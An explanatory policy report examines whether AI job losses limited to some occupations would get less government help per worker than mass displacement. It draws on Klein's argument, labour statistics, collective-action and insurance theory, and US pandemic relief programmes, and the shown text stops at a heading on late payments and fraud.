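# Why partial AI job displacement may get a weaker policy response than mass displacement

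## The claim that smaller job losses get less help

Displacement is the loss of a job because employers no longer want people to do the work, rather than because of the worker's own conduct. Machines and imports have displaced workers in the past, and artificial intelligence (AI) can now do so by taking over tasks people were paid to do, such as drafting text, writing code or answering customers. Governments may respond by paying benefits to people who have lost work, funding retraining, or slowing the change with tariffs or staffing rules, or they may rely on their existing welfare state.

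Governments may do less for each displaced worker when fewer people lose their jobs at once. Mass displacement means simultaneous job loss across most occupations, large enough to raise national unemployment by many percentage points. Partial displacement is limited to some occupations, or a few percent of the workforce, while total employment stays roughly steady. It is called occupation-specific displacement when it affects one line of work, such as translation or customer support, across many firms and places. Mass displacement is surely worse for a country as a whole, but it may not be worse for the individual worker, who might get less help if few others lose their jobs.

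### Klein's argument

In his May 2026 New York Times column *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen*, Ezra Klein suggested that a world where AI displaces 8 million workers might be harder to handle than one where it displaces 80 million.

Most of the column argues against panic. Klein reports warnings from AI executives, including a forecast by Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic that up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He then turns to economists who doubt these warnings. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago expects richer societies to spend more on services in which the human element matters. Eldar Maksymov, an accounting professor, points out that the number of accountants quadrupled in the four decades after the first electronic spreadsheet appeared in 1979, because cheaper calculation raised demand for it. Klein therefore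 thinks full automation and mass unemployment are unlikely, though he rules out neither. He expects AI to take some jobs, and he thinks this is the outcome the United States is least prepared for.

Klein supports the claim with two precedents and a prediction. During the Covid pandemic, he argues, the shock was so total that Americans stopped blaming workers for their misfortunes, and the government built a system of income support under which millions of people prospered while much of the economy was shut. Competition from China, by contrast, eliminated around 2 million jobs on the best estimates. That loss was small relative to the whole economy but devastating for particular communities, and the country did very little for them. Klein predicts that the government might act if everyone with a marketing degree or a trucking job were unemployed. But if unemployment among marketers or truckers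 "merely triples", he expects the old pattern, in which workers hear suggestions that they are at fault, get a few months of unemployment insurance (UI) and some retraining that does not work, and are then neglected. UI is the joint federal and state system that pays laid-off workers a share of their past wages for a limited time.

The mechanism is blame. Many people will attribute unemployment to personal failings when one marketer in eight is out of work, but nobody can plausibly do so when nearly everyone is. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report on policy for AI and work from the think tank Brookings, cites the political scientist John Kingdon's conclusion that a condition, however unfortunate, becomes a policy "problem" only once enough voters and officials believe it must change. A small loss is less likely to meet that test. The report adds that the United States has a particular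 history of judging who deserves help.

Klein's two historical cases are weak evidence for this claim, though, because the pandemic and Chinese competition differ in more than size. Covid closures came within weeks, in every state, often by government order, and most people expected them to end. Import competition built up over years and hit some towns far harder than others. Any of those differences could explain why the pandemic drew more generous help. The example of the marketers and truckers illustrates the claim but doesn't support it.

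The claim may also be truer of some countries than of others. In *AI and Jobs*, the economist Jared Bernstein (writing as econjared) largely accepted Klein's economics but added that American workers "operate without a net" compared with workers in most other advanced economies. Displaced workers depend less on lawmakers' attention in countries where standing benefits are generous. If those benefits are meagre, any further help requires a new political decision, and the number of people displaced can then matter a great deal.

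### How 8 million people can vanish into ordinary turnover

Job turnover is constant. Klein says roughly 5 million people in the US are hired each month and about 5 million leave or lose their jobs. Recent figures are similar, with 5.4 million hires and 5.2 million separations in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026).

Most of these separations are not displacement. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Summary* (2026), 3.4 million of September's 5.3 million separations were quits, which are generally the worker's own choice. Another 313,000 were retirements, deaths, transfers and the like. The remaining 1.6 million were layoffs and discharges, which employers initiate, and even these include people fired for poor work.

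The government runs a separate survey of displaced workers every two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that 7.4 million people aged 20 and over lost or left a job from January 2023 through December 2025 because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or their position or shift was abolished. That is nearly Klein's 8 million, in only three years and from all these causes combined, yet Klein reports an unemployment rate of 4.3 percent for March 2026, slightly below the 4.4 percent of March 2020. His 8 million would presumably come on top of this ordinary displacement. Still, the comparison suggests how much job loss a large economy can have without a crisis appearing in the headline figures.

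The American labour force, everyone who has a job or is looking for one, numbered 170.7 million in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Eight million people are 4.7 percent of that, and 80 million are 47 percent. Whether losing 8 million jobs would be noticeable depends on how quickly it happened, which Klein doesn't specify. If all 8 million people lost their jobs in a single month and none found another, unemployment would rise from 7.1 million to 15.1 million people and the unemployment rate from 4.1 to 8.8 percent, an increase no government could overlook.

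Spread the same loss evenly over five years and it comes to about 133,000 people a month, or 8 percent of monthly layoffs and discharges and 2.5 percent of all separations. The extra unemployment at any one time is roughly the monthly flow multiplied by the months each person needs to find work:

extra unemployed ≈ people displaced per month × average months out of work

If the losses are spread over five years and the average job search takes six months, 800,000 of these workers are unemployed at any given time, which raises the unemployment rate by about half a percentage point. If the losses all happen within one year, the figures are 4 million people and 2.3 points, a rise as large as in a recession. The effect of losing 8 million jobs can therefore range from a gradual rise in unemployment to a national emergency, and only the gradual case fits comfortably within the definition of partial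 displacement.

Gradual job losses are hard to detect. After late reports came in, the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its count of layoffs and discharges for August 2026 by 127,000, almost the whole monthly displacement in the five-year example. In the household survey used to calculate the unemployment rate, a monthly change in employment has to reach about 650,000 before the bureau treats it as statistically significant. The bureau also breaks down its turnover figures by industry and establishment size, but not by occupation. A translator laid off by a hospital and one laid off by a publisher are therefore counted under different industries, and the release would not show that translators were losing jobs.

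Some displaced workers drop out of the unemployment rate because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 15.7 percent of displaced workers who had held their lost job for at least three years were neither working nor looking for work in January 2026. The national rate can even fall for this reason. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that the rate fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, although employers cut a net 6,000 jobs, because about 178,000 people had left the labour force. Analysts' reactions ranged from celebration to alarm.

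Klein's tripling follows the same arithmetic on a smaller scale. If an occupation has 1 million people and a 4 percent unemployment rate, tripling that rate puts another 80,000 of them out of work. That is a disaster for the occupation, but it raises the national unemployment rate by only about 0.05 points. And because 88 percent of the occupation still has work, it is easy to blame the other 12 percent for being unemployed.

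### Less in total, or less for each person

Klein's claim would be trivial if it meant only that governments spend less in total when fewer people lose their jobs. A government that gave $10,000 to every displaced worker would spend $80 billion on 8 million people and $800 billion on 80 million, but it would be unfair to call the smaller programme a weaker response, since each worker would get the same amount.

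The claim worth testing concerns each victim. Total aid is a product of three quantities:

total aid = N × s × b

If N people are displaced, a share s of them get aid, and each recipient's aid is worth b, then aid per displaced worker is s × b. Klein's claim implies that s × b is lower when N is small, so displacing ten times as many people would lead to more than ten times the spending on aid.

Klein's claim is surprising because helping fewer people costs less. At $50,000 per person, helping 8 million people would cost $400 billion, which Congress could find if it wanted to. Helping 80 million would cost $4 trillion, at a time when nearly half the labour force had stopped paying tax on wages. A government that considered only its budget would be more generous to small groups than to large ones. For Klein to be right, something in the politics of a large shock, whether fear, visibility or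 the absence of blame, has to matter more than the extra cost.

A smaller payment might also simply match a smaller need, because someone who loses a job while employers are hiring 5.4 million people a month has better odds of finding another than someone who loses it along with half the workforce. Klein's phrase "harder to handle" obscures this, since it could mean harder for the government or harder for the worker. A case supports his claim only if the aid was low compared with what people had lost.

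### Five yardsticks

Pandemic cheques, tariffs and retraining vouchers are awkward to compare. Five yardsticks make it possible, and Klein's claim implies something about most of them.

| Yardstick | What it measures | What to expect after a small loss if Klein is right |
|---|---|---|
| Aid per displaced worker | Money and services, in dollars or as a replacement rate (benefits as a share of the worker's former wage) | A lower amount |
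| Share reached | Recipients as a share of everyone the shock displaced | Many people left out |
| Speed | Time from the job loss to the first payment or service | Long delays |
| Duration | How long the aid lasts, set against how long the loss lasts | Aid that runs out first |
| Compensation or restriction | Whether the government paid the losers or slowed the change | No clear prediction |

The amount of help needs to be considered together with the share of displaced workers who receive it. Programmes usually publish the amount per recipient, which can make them look more generous than they are. If one displaced worker in ten receives $20,000, the average is $2,000 per displaced worker. The duration of help also needs to be compared with how long people are out of work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 27.6 percent of unemployed Americans in October 2026 had been jobless for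 27 weeks or more, so a benefit that ends after half a year leaves some people without support even if it starts promptly and pays well.

This report separates compensation from restriction because spending alone is a misleading measure of the policy response. Compensation is money or services for people who have lost work, such as benefits, training, relocation aid or wage insurance (which covers part of the gap between an old wage and a lower new one). Restriction means rules that slow or limit the change, such as tariffs, bans on automation, staffing requirements and licensing. Brookings similarly distinguishes "buffers" from "brakes". A licensing rule may cost the government almost nothing and still be worth a full salary to the worker whose job it saves. An occupation that won such a rule would have received a strong response, even with little or no spending in the budget.

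### Rival views

Some people doubt that small job losses would get a weak policy response, or that a weak response would be a mistake. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a review for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, describes a camp of market optimists, including venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen, who expect new jobs to outnumber lost ones without any change in policy. In their view, a small shock needs no special response. Recent data on displaced workers partly support them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 66.1 percent of long-tenured workers displaced in 2023–25 had jobs again by January 2026. But among those who went from one full-time job to another and reported their pay, only about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the survey two years earlier.

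Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, expects small shocks to bring backlash and overreaction. He argues in the ChinaTalk interview *how ai becomes a political crisis* that politicians have every incentive to amplify even slight AI unemployment, so 20,000 lost jobs in one place could become a national story. He also warns against responding with job protections so rigid that firms stop hiring. His prediction of backlash is the most direct challenge to Klein, because it implies that a small number of victims can be politically powerful. Both could be right if the backlash led to restrictions on AI but little money for people already out of work.

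Others hold that aid should never depend on the cause of the job loss. The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a think tank close to the labour movement, leans this way. It considers American protections for workers to have been weak long before AI, and it prefers broad improvements to AI-specific schemes. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) describes a similar proposal from 1973, when President Richard Nixon wanted to phase out special aid for workers hurt by imports in favour of better unemployment benefits for all. Under such a system, the number of people who lost their jobs would not affect how much help each of them got, provided the benefits were good enough.

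## Why small groups of losers win aid in some cases and not in others

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake often get more from government than much larger groups whose members each have little at stake. A few companies may win a tariff, for example, even if most of the population loses as a result. If the same is true of job losses, workers in a single ruined occupation should do well at winning aid, because each has a livelihood at stake while each taxpayer would pay only a few dollars, but Klein expects them to do poorly.

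Both could be right, because they mean different things by a small group.

### Why displaced workers rarely organise

Olson started from the free-rider problem. If lobbying wins aid for a group, every member benefits, including those who did nothing, and one person's dues are very unlikely to decide the outcome. Each member is therefore better off leaving the work to others. He concluded that self-interested people in a large group will not voluntarily act for the group, even if they all agree on what they want.

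The number of members is crucial. Suppose every $100 of lobbying wins $1,000 of extra aid, which the members share equally. Someone who pays the $100 gets back:

own return = $1,000 ÷ number of members

If the group has two companies, the one that pays $100 gets $500 back. With ten members, the payer breaks even. With 80,000 members, as in the earlier example of tripled unemployment, the payer gets back about one cent. Nobody would pay, even though the group would get back ten times the amount spent.

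So a group is small in this sense only if it has few members. Eighty thousand jobless marketers are a tiny share of the country, but they would be about as hard to organise as consumers or taxpayers.

Large groups can still organise if they have what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards for people who contribute or penalties for those who don't. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives several examples. Unions have often made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations get most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates that farmers receive from affiliated cooperatives and insurers. Doctors' and lawyers' associations offer certification, referrals and insurance. Most of these incentives depend on having a job or running a business, so they lose their effect when someone is laid off. Olson wrote that the unemployed are "nowhere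 organized for collective action". They can't make membership a condition of employment, and they don't gather in one place as workers do.

Displaced workers therefore have a much better chance if their organisation existed before the losses began. Building one usually takes a long time, even with good leaders. The political scientist David Truman argued that hardship creates new organisations, but Olson thought the history of unions contradicted this. Britain's major national unions date from the calm period after 1850 rather than the Industrial Revolution, and American unions grew most before and during the two world wars, not between 1929 and 1933. Olson conceded that the law may have played a part, since Britain banned unions for some of the Industrial Revolution.

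Members also need to think of themselves as a group and to stay in it after the loss. A farmer who has a terrible year is still a farmer and probably still belongs to the same farm organisation. A marketer who loses a job may be selling houses a year later, with little reason to campaign for other marketers. Social pressure can sometimes replace dues and rules, but Olson argues that it works mainly in small groups, or in large ones made up of many small branches. Adam Smith observed that townspeople organise easily while people scattered across the countryside do not. Better transport and communications have made distance less of an obstacle in rich countries, but translators who lose work one at a time in different cities may still never meet.

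The people who still have jobs in a shrinking occupation can keep it organised, but they want restrictions that protect their jobs, while their laid-off colleagues need compensation. A well-organised occupation might therefore win staffing rules for its remaining members but no compensation for those already laid off.

In 1965, Olson listed white-collar workers among the large groups with no organisation to look after their interests. Many of the jobs AI executives now expect to automate are white-collar.

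### Who would have to pay

Organised workers may still lose if the people who would pay for their aid are better organised. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs fall on a few people or many, and whether their benefits go to a few or many. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of the book, sets out the four combinations and Wilson's name for the politics of each. The examples in this table apply Wilson's categories to job loss.

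| | Many people pay | A few people or firms pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people benefit** | Majoritarian politics: higher unemployment benefits for everyone, from general taxes | Entrepreneurial politics: the same benefits, from a levy on AI companies |
| **A few people benefit** | Client politics: special aid for displaced translators, from general taxes | Interest-group politics: a rule that publishers must employ human translators |

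Special aid for one occupation ought to be fairly easy to pass. If about 164 million employed Americans split the cost of a $1 billion programme equally, each would pay about $6, and hardly anyone would fight over that. But someone still has to demand the programme, and unorganised workers may not. Restrictions and levies are harder to win because employers or AI companies would bear much of the cost, and a handful of large AI companies is the kind of group Olson expected to lobby effectively.

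Wilson did not regard his grid as a complete theory. He thought a single explanation of regulatory politics would be about as helpful as a single explanation of disease. DeLong also cites a question from another reviewer, Peter Schuck, about the common situation in which nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will get the benefits. With AI, workers often don't know whether they will be paying for unemployment benefits or collecting them.

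### Aid as insurance

Voters may support aid for the unemployed because they might need it themselves. This motive is strong when most people face a similar risk and weak when a few people face most of the risk.

Suppose 5 percent of workers are in exposed occupations and have a 30 percent risk of losing their jobs, while the other 95 percent have a 3 percent risk. The average risk is:

0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 3% = 4.35%

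The government pays a benefit b to each worker who loses a job, and funds it with a flat tax t on everyone who still has one. If the average risk is a, the budget balances when:

t = b × a ÷ (1 − a)

A worker whose own risk is r receives b with probability r and pays t with probability 1 − r. The expected gain from the scheme is therefore:

r × b − (1 − r) × t = b × (r − a) ÷ (1 − a)

A worker's expected gain is positive only if their own risk is higher than the average. With a benefit of $20,000, the tax is about $910. Workers in the exposed occupations gain about $5,360 each in expectation, and everyone else loses about $280. Ninety-five percent of voters are net payers, so they could easily vote the scheme down.

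When exposed workers face a higher risk, they need the scheme more, but the majority has more reason to oppose it. If the exposed workers' risk doubles to 60 percent, the average risk rises to 5.85 percent, and everyone else's expected loss from the scheme rises from $280 to about $605.

Now suppose everyone faces a 15 percent risk. The tax rises to about $3,530, nearly four times the original amount, but nobody expects to pay in more than they get back, because everyone's risk is the same. Anyone who is risk-averse, meaning they would accept a modest certain loss to avoid a small chance of a much bigger one, wants the scheme. The more expensive programme is therefore easier to pass, which may answer the objection that helping a few people should be politically easier because it costs less.

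Net payers might still support the scheme, since people often buy insurance that costs more than their expected claims. Suppose a low-risk worker earns $50,000, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. The scheme is worth its expected loss of $280 to this worker if losing the job would leave only $10,000 to live on, but not if savings, a spouse's wage or existing benefits would provide $26,000. If all workers shared a 15 percent risk, this worker would want the scheme in either case. A low-risk majority is therefore hardest to persuade to pay for a small group's losses when its members have other money to fall back on.

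### Before anyone knows who will lose

The same scheme can win far more support if people vote on it before they know whose jobs are at risk. Suppose the workforce is divided into 20 occupational groups of equal size. Everyone knows that AI will soon raise one group's risk of job loss to 30 percent while the others stay at 3 percent, but nobody knows which group it will be. Each worker has a 1 in 20 chance of being in that group, so everyone's risk is 4.35 percent, the same as the average. The tax, the benefit and the coming job losses are identical to those in the first example, but no one yet expects to pay in more than they get back, and every risk-averse worker wants the cover. Once the high-risk group is known, the other 95 percent of workers have a financial reason to stop supporting the scheme.

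Better forecasts could therefore make insurance less popular. Iversen and Rehm (2022) found that making information about people's risks more accurate and easier to share tends to break up insurance pools and polarise opinion about the welfare state. Forecasts of which occupations AI will replace might do the same, by reassuring most workers that they will never need the insurance.

But uncertainty can also prevent reform. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that voters are biased towards the status quo when they can't identify some of the winners and losers beforehand. Suppose a reform would give $3,000 each to 60 voters out of 100 and cost the other 40 voters $2,000 each. If all the voters knew which group they were in, it would pass by 60 votes to 40. But if only 45 voters know they will gain, the other 55 know that 15 of them will gain and 40 will lose, but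 not which. Each of the 55 expects to lose about $640, so they all vote against the reform and it fails, even though most voters would have gained from it. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that some such reforms would keep enough support to survive if a government adopted them anyway.

The introductory example in *Resistance to Reform* assumes majority rule and risk-neutral voters, who care only about their average gain, as Ciccone explains in a comment on the paper. An early vote on unemployment insurance differs in two ways. Voters are probably risk-averse, and uncertainty gives the many who will end up paying a chance of being among the few who gain a lot. In the reform example, uncertainty groups a few eventual winners with many losers.

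Early uncertainty about who will lose work is therefore more likely to help a program that pays whoever turns out to need it than a policy whose benefits are in doubt. Workers might support automatic payments but hesitate over a restriction on AI that could either save their job or keep them from getting a better one.

### What the evidence on risk shows

The political scientist Philipp Rehm tested the insurance argument on individuals and countries. In *Social Policy by Popular Demand*, he found that a person's risk of unemployment, along with income, is a key predictor of support for unemployment benefits. Benefits also replace a larger share of lost wages in countries where that risk is spread more evenly.

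Opinion on other kinds of social insurance fits this pattern. In *Risk Pools and Social Policy Generosity*, Rehm (2016) reports that 98 percent of survey respondents thought the government should be responsible for providing health care for the sick. Similarly, 96.1 percent thought it should be responsible for a decent standard of living for the old, but only 67.8 percent thought so for the unemployed. Almost everyone expects to get sick or old, whereas many workers feel secure in their jobs. But people rarely blame anyone for growing old, so the same figures could also support Klein's explanation.

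Ethnic diversity can weaken empathy between citizens and make welfare less generous. Jantti, Jaynes and Roemer argued that unequal unemployment risk also affects how generous welfare is, because it makes people disagree about taxes and benefits. They analysed the American states and 13 rich countries and reported strong evidence that the two mechanisms are distinct.

A Spanish study, *Risk aversion and inequity aversion in demand for unemployment benefits*, found that workers wanted more spending on unemployment benefits when unemployment in their area rose. The results were consistent with a desire for insurance and gave little support to the alternative explanation that workers disliked inequality. This suggests that even a local shock can increase support for benefits, provided people who still have jobs start to worry about losing them.

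Comparisons between countries are less convincing, because a country with equal risks may also have stronger unions, different parties or a different history. *Is Social Policy ‘Popularly Demanded’?*, a preliminary study by Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, avoids part of this problem by following American states from 1991 to 2007. It measures how unequally unemployment was distributed across nine broad occupational groups and compares this with each state's replacement rate. Changes in the replacement rate did not track changes in this inequality. Union density didn't explain them either, which is a problem for theories that emphasise organisation. The test may have missed a real effect, because the nine groups are too broad to show what happens to translators or accountants. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that legislators quickly adjust benefits as risks change.

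Using international survey data from 2006, they confirmed Rehm's finding that people in riskier occupations want more spending on the unemployed. But they also found that these people are less likely to vote and take an interest in politics, so politicians often hear least from the workers with the strongest reason to demand help.

### Blame

If voters blame laid-off workers for losing their jobs, aid could stay low even if it cost other voters almost nothing. Klein relies on this explanation but cites no survey or experiment to support it. A survey could test it directly by describing the same jobless person to all respondents and varying only the share of that person's colleagues who had also lost their jobs. The respondents would need to work in unrelated fields, so that the share didn't change how they saw their own risk of losing a job. If they were more willing to help when most of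 the colleagues had been laid off, Klein's explanation would look much stronger.

Existing studies address this only indirectly. The Spanish finding suggests that self-protection can explain much of the extra support for benefits when unemployment rises, without any change in how people judge the unemployed. However, the study doesn't rule out a role for blame, because disliking inequality isn't the same as deciding who is at fault. *COVID‐19 Labor Market Protection and Support for the Welfare State* (Zola 2024) compares people in the four largest European economies who lost their jobs in the pandemic with people who kept theirs through government retention schemes. Those who lost their jobs supported the welfare state more, even though the two groups were in similar material positions. Zola suggests that they may have come to see the world as riskier. This also suggests that perceived risk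 matters, although the study covers the views of the affected workers rather than other people's sympathy for them.

The blame and insurance explanations also have different implications for small occupations. Suppose AI wipes out an occupation of 20,000 people. Few voters would fear the same fate, so the insurance motive would be weak. But nobody could plausibly say that all 20,000 were lazy or bad at their jobs. If Klein is right about blame, they should get more sympathy than 80,000 people who lose their jobs in an occupation where most workers keep theirs. The share of an occupation out of work would then matter, as well as the number of people.

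### Voters who react to other people's losses

Job losses can influence many more votes than the number of people laid off. The political scientist Andy Hall describes two studies of this effect in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026). George Stigler observed in 1973 that economic downturns shift far more votes than the people they directly harm could account for. Stephen Ansolabehere, Marc Meredith and Erik Snowberg later proposed an explanation they called "mecro-economic voting", in which people judge the national economy by how their neighbours, friends and others like themselves are doing, rather than by official statistics. An accountant with a secure job might therefore vote differently after several friends in marketing lose theirs.

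If so, a displaced group can have political influence without being large or well organised, as long as its members know, or resemble, a lot of other voters. That may help white-collar workers in big cities, who have wide professional networks, more than it helps people in an isolated town.

Hall nevertheless expects little backlash until the losses are large. He counts negative feeling as backlash only if it comes with concrete demands for punitive policies. He predicts that this will start if unemployment rises by at least 2 percentage points and there is a clear public narrative that AI is to blame.

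The 2-point threshold comes from research on presidential elections. Recent estimates suggest that a 1-point rise in unemployment goes with a loss of about 1 point in the vote share of the president's party. A 2-point rise would then lower the Republican vote share by about 2 points in 2028, and a swing of that size would have been enough to defeat Donald Trump in 2024. Hall calls the threshold "obviously arbitrary" and adds, "I'm speculating". The estimates come from periods when unemployment generally rose as growth fell, so they may not apply if AI puts people out of work while the economy booms. The link between the economy and votes has also weakened as politics has become more polarised.

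A two-point rise in unemployment means another 3.4 million people out of work at the same time. If each displaced worker takes six months to find a job, employers would have to displace about 570,000 people a month to keep unemployment that high. Klein's 8 million would cross the threshold if they lost their jobs in little more than a year, but not if the losses were spread over five years. To reach the threshold, unemployment would have to triple at the same time in more than 40 occupations of 1 million people each.

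Hall's threshold therefore mostly supports Klein's view of gradual losses, but the response once it is crossed might not be what Klein has in mind. Hall expects demands for bans on AI in particular sectors, rules requiring workers' consent to automation, and much higher taxes on AI companies. Some of those taxes could fund aid, but the bans and consent rules would do little for people who had already lost their jobs.

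A national threshold could also miss smaller losses that matter locally. Anton Leicht gives the example of 20,000 jobs lost in one place. That would raise the national unemployment rate by about 0.01 percentage points, yet it might dominate politics in that state. Hall's estimates are for the national vote, so they are of little use in judging such cases.

Mass unemployment doesn't guarantee generous aid by itself either. Hall attributes the New Deal, the economic reforms of the 1930s, partly to pressure from organised movements, including a campaign for old-age pensions and strikes in which workers occupied their factories. He also thinks the financial elite's own losses helped. In an AI boom the elite might be getting richer, which could make voters angrier but leave the most influential people less inclined to share voters' fears.

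Hall's main advice to AI companies is to publish better data on how AI is changing work. This data could help the public establish that AI caused a loss. But if Iversen and Rehm are right, the same data could also reduce support for insurance by showing most voters that their own jobs are safe.

### What to look for in past cases

These explanations can be tested against past cases of job loss. The table gives a prediction for each factor and the kind of case that would count against it.

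| Factor | When to expect a stronger response | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Workers in most occupations fear for their own jobs | A narrow group gets generous aid although few other voters share its risk |
| Organisation | Workers had a union or association before the losses and stay in it | Unorganised workers do just as well after a similar loss |
| Geography | Victims live close together in a politically important place | Scattered victims get equally good help |
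| Blame | Almost everyone in an occupation loses work, or the government caused the loss | Clearly blameless workers get no more than others |
| Visibility of the cause | Voters can trace the loss to one event, employer or technology | A loss with a disputed cause gets equally fast and generous aid |

The prediction about geography is the least certain. People who live close together can organise more easily, and their representatives have a strong reason to fight for them. But if all the job losses fall on a few towns, voters elsewhere may not know anyone affected and may be indifferent.

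How well workers are organised may also affect the kind of help they get more than the amount. Unions and professional associations mostly represent people who still have jobs, so they should win more restrictions on AI than compensation for people who lose their jobs. Widely shared risk should lead to more compensation than restriction, because voters who don't know which jobs will disappear can insure against job loss more easily than they can protect every occupation.

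Large shocks often affect many people, are easy to see and aren't the victims' fault, so it is hard to tell which of these factors led to aid. Comparing small groups makes it easier to separate them. If two occupations lose similar numbers of jobs and only the organised one gets help, the number of victims can't explain the difference.

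## Pandemic relief in the United States, 2020–21

Klein's example of a generous response is the relief Congress passed during the Covid pandemic. In spring 2020, almost every condition that might lead voters to help the unemployed was present. Over the next 18 months, some of those conditions faded, and so did support for the relief, while millions of people were still out of work.

### From the first layoffs to the last relief act

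William Beach, commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reported in *Commissioner's Statement on the Employment Situation News Release* (2020) that employers cut 881,000 jobs in March 2020 and another 20.5 million in April. The unemployment rate rose from 4.4 percent in March to 14.7 percent in April, the highest rate and the largest monthly rise since the series began in 1948. The true rate may have been almost 5 percentage points higher, because interviewers recorded many people as employed but absent when their workplaces had closed. Leisure and hospitality lost 47 percent of its jobs, but every major industry sector shrank, and dentists' offices cut 503,000 jobs.

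Congress acted before most of the job losses showed up in the statistics. The Senate unanimously passed the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act on March 25, ten days after Majority Leader Mitch McConnell set out his priorities for it. The House passed it on March 27, and President Trump signed it that afternoon. Democracy in Action notes that the first record count of new unemployment claims, 3.28 million in one week, came out on March 26, the day after the Senate vote. Senators were therefore responding to visible closures and expected job losses rather than to a measured rise in unemployment.

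The CARES Act was worth over $2 trillion. Congress passed a smaller package in December 2020 and the American Rescue Plan in March 2021. In *The Fiscal Policy Response to the Pandemic* (2021), the economist Christina Romer put the total for all the pandemic legislation at $5.2 trillion, about four times the size of the 2009 stimulus act.

### What each programme paid

Five programmes provided money to workers, households and small firms. The costs below for the three unemployment programmes cover only 2020 and come from *Lessons Learned from Expanded Unemployment Insurance during COVID-19* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2022). The costs for the other two are Romer's totals for all the relief acts.

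| Programme | What it paid | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly supplement | $600 a week on top of any unemployment benefit until July 2020; $300 in September and October 2020 and from January to September 2021 | $282 billion |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) | Benefits for the self-employed and others outside the regular system | $80 billion |
| Extra weeks | Up to 53 more weeks for people who had used up their state benefits | $29 billion |
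| Cheques to households | $1,200, then $600, then $1,400 per adult below an income limit | $870 billion |
| Paycheck Protection Program | Loans to small firms, which the government forgave if they mostly spent the money on payroll | $808 billion |

By April 2022 the three unemployment programmes had paid out $663.8 billion, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2022).

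Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) was the biggest change to who could get help. Regular unemployment insurance generally covers employees with a sufficient work history who lost a job through no fault of their own. PUA also covered freelancers, gig workers, people seeking part-time work and those who had to stay home with a sick relative. It soon accounted for about 40 percent of all claims. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* that the average payment was $232 a week before the supplement.

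For a while, states also did little to check whether claimants were to blame for their unemployment. They waived the requirement to look for work and relaxed the rule that former employers must confirm that a claimant wasn't fired for cause.

Most of the $5.2 trillion didn't go to people who had lost work. Extra unemployment benefits made up 14 percent of it, and the cheques made up 17 percent. Romer criticises the cheques because most of the money went to people who still had their jobs, including couples earning up to $198,000, and because the amounts were too small to support people who had lost theirs.

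The Paycheck Protection Program was an expensive way to prevent layoffs. Two research teams compared firms just below the program's size limit with firms just above it and found that employment had fallen only slightly less at the eligible firms. Romer reports that the program cost $224,000 per job saved by one study's estimate and $377,000 by the other's, largely because many firms would have kept their staff anyway. Unemployment benefits cost far less per person. Ganong and colleagues report that states paid $572 billion in state and federal benefits to 31 million jobless workers in 2020, or about $18,500 each.

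### Benefits larger than wages

Regular benefits replace about half of a typical worker's old wage. Adding a flat $600 to that gives:

replacement rate ≈ 50% + $600 ÷ old weekly wage

Someone who had earned $400 a week therefore received about 200 percent of that wage in benefits, and someone who had earned $1,200 received about 100 percent. States cap weekly benefits, so the actual rate was lower for well-paid workers.

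In 2020, the economists Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra applied each state's benefit rules to data on workers' earnings and found that the median replacement rate was 145 percent with the $600 supplement. The simple formula also gives 145 percent for a wage of $630, which was about the middle of their distribution. A typical worker in the bottom fifth of earners could get more than twice their old wage. The economists calculated that 76 percent of workers eligible for regular benefits could get more than they had earned. The later $300 supplement brought the median down to roughly 100 percent.

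Congress chose $600 to replace an average worker's whole wage, but it unintentionally paid most people more than their wages because the layoffs fell mostly on lower earners. According to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2020), 47 Republicans voted to cap benefits at a person's previous earnings, but states said they would need six to eight months to set up their systems. Ron Wyden, who negotiated for the Democrats, recalled in the Congressional Record (2020) that he had also proposed basic wage replacement, and that the labour secretary had told him states couldn't administer it. Bloomberg Law's *State Unemployment Officials Unite Against Wage-Replacement Plan* reported that the states' trade group later gave a shorter estimate of four to 12 weeks or more, and still advised Congress to keep a flat amount.

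Replacing 100 percent of wages would still have been extraordinary by American standards. But the additional 45 percentage points resulted largely from old computers, so in assessing Klein's claim, they shouldn't count as evidence of how much sympathy a mass shock creates.

### Effects on poverty and hardship

Ganong and colleagues cite an estimate that expanded unemployment benefits lowered the official poverty rate in 2020 by 1.4 percentage points, and by 2.5 points among Black households. The real effect was probably larger, because the survey behind the estimate recorded only 40 percent of the benefits paid. The Census Bureau's supplemental poverty rate counts relief cheques, tax credits and non-cash aid. It was about 9 percent in 2020 and 7.8 percent in 2021, then rose to 12.4 percent in 2022, after the relief had ended.

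*Association Between Receipt of Unemployment Insurance and Food Insecurity* (Raifman, Bor and Venkataramani, 2021) followed 1,119 adults who had lost work. Receiving unemployment benefits was associated with a 35 percent relative decline in food insecurity. People who received benefits may have differed in other ways from those who didn't, but the direction of the result fits bank records studied by Ganong and colleagues, which show that jobless workers' spending rose by more than 20 percent when the $600 weekly supplement arrived and dropped when it stopped.

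### Late payments and fraud

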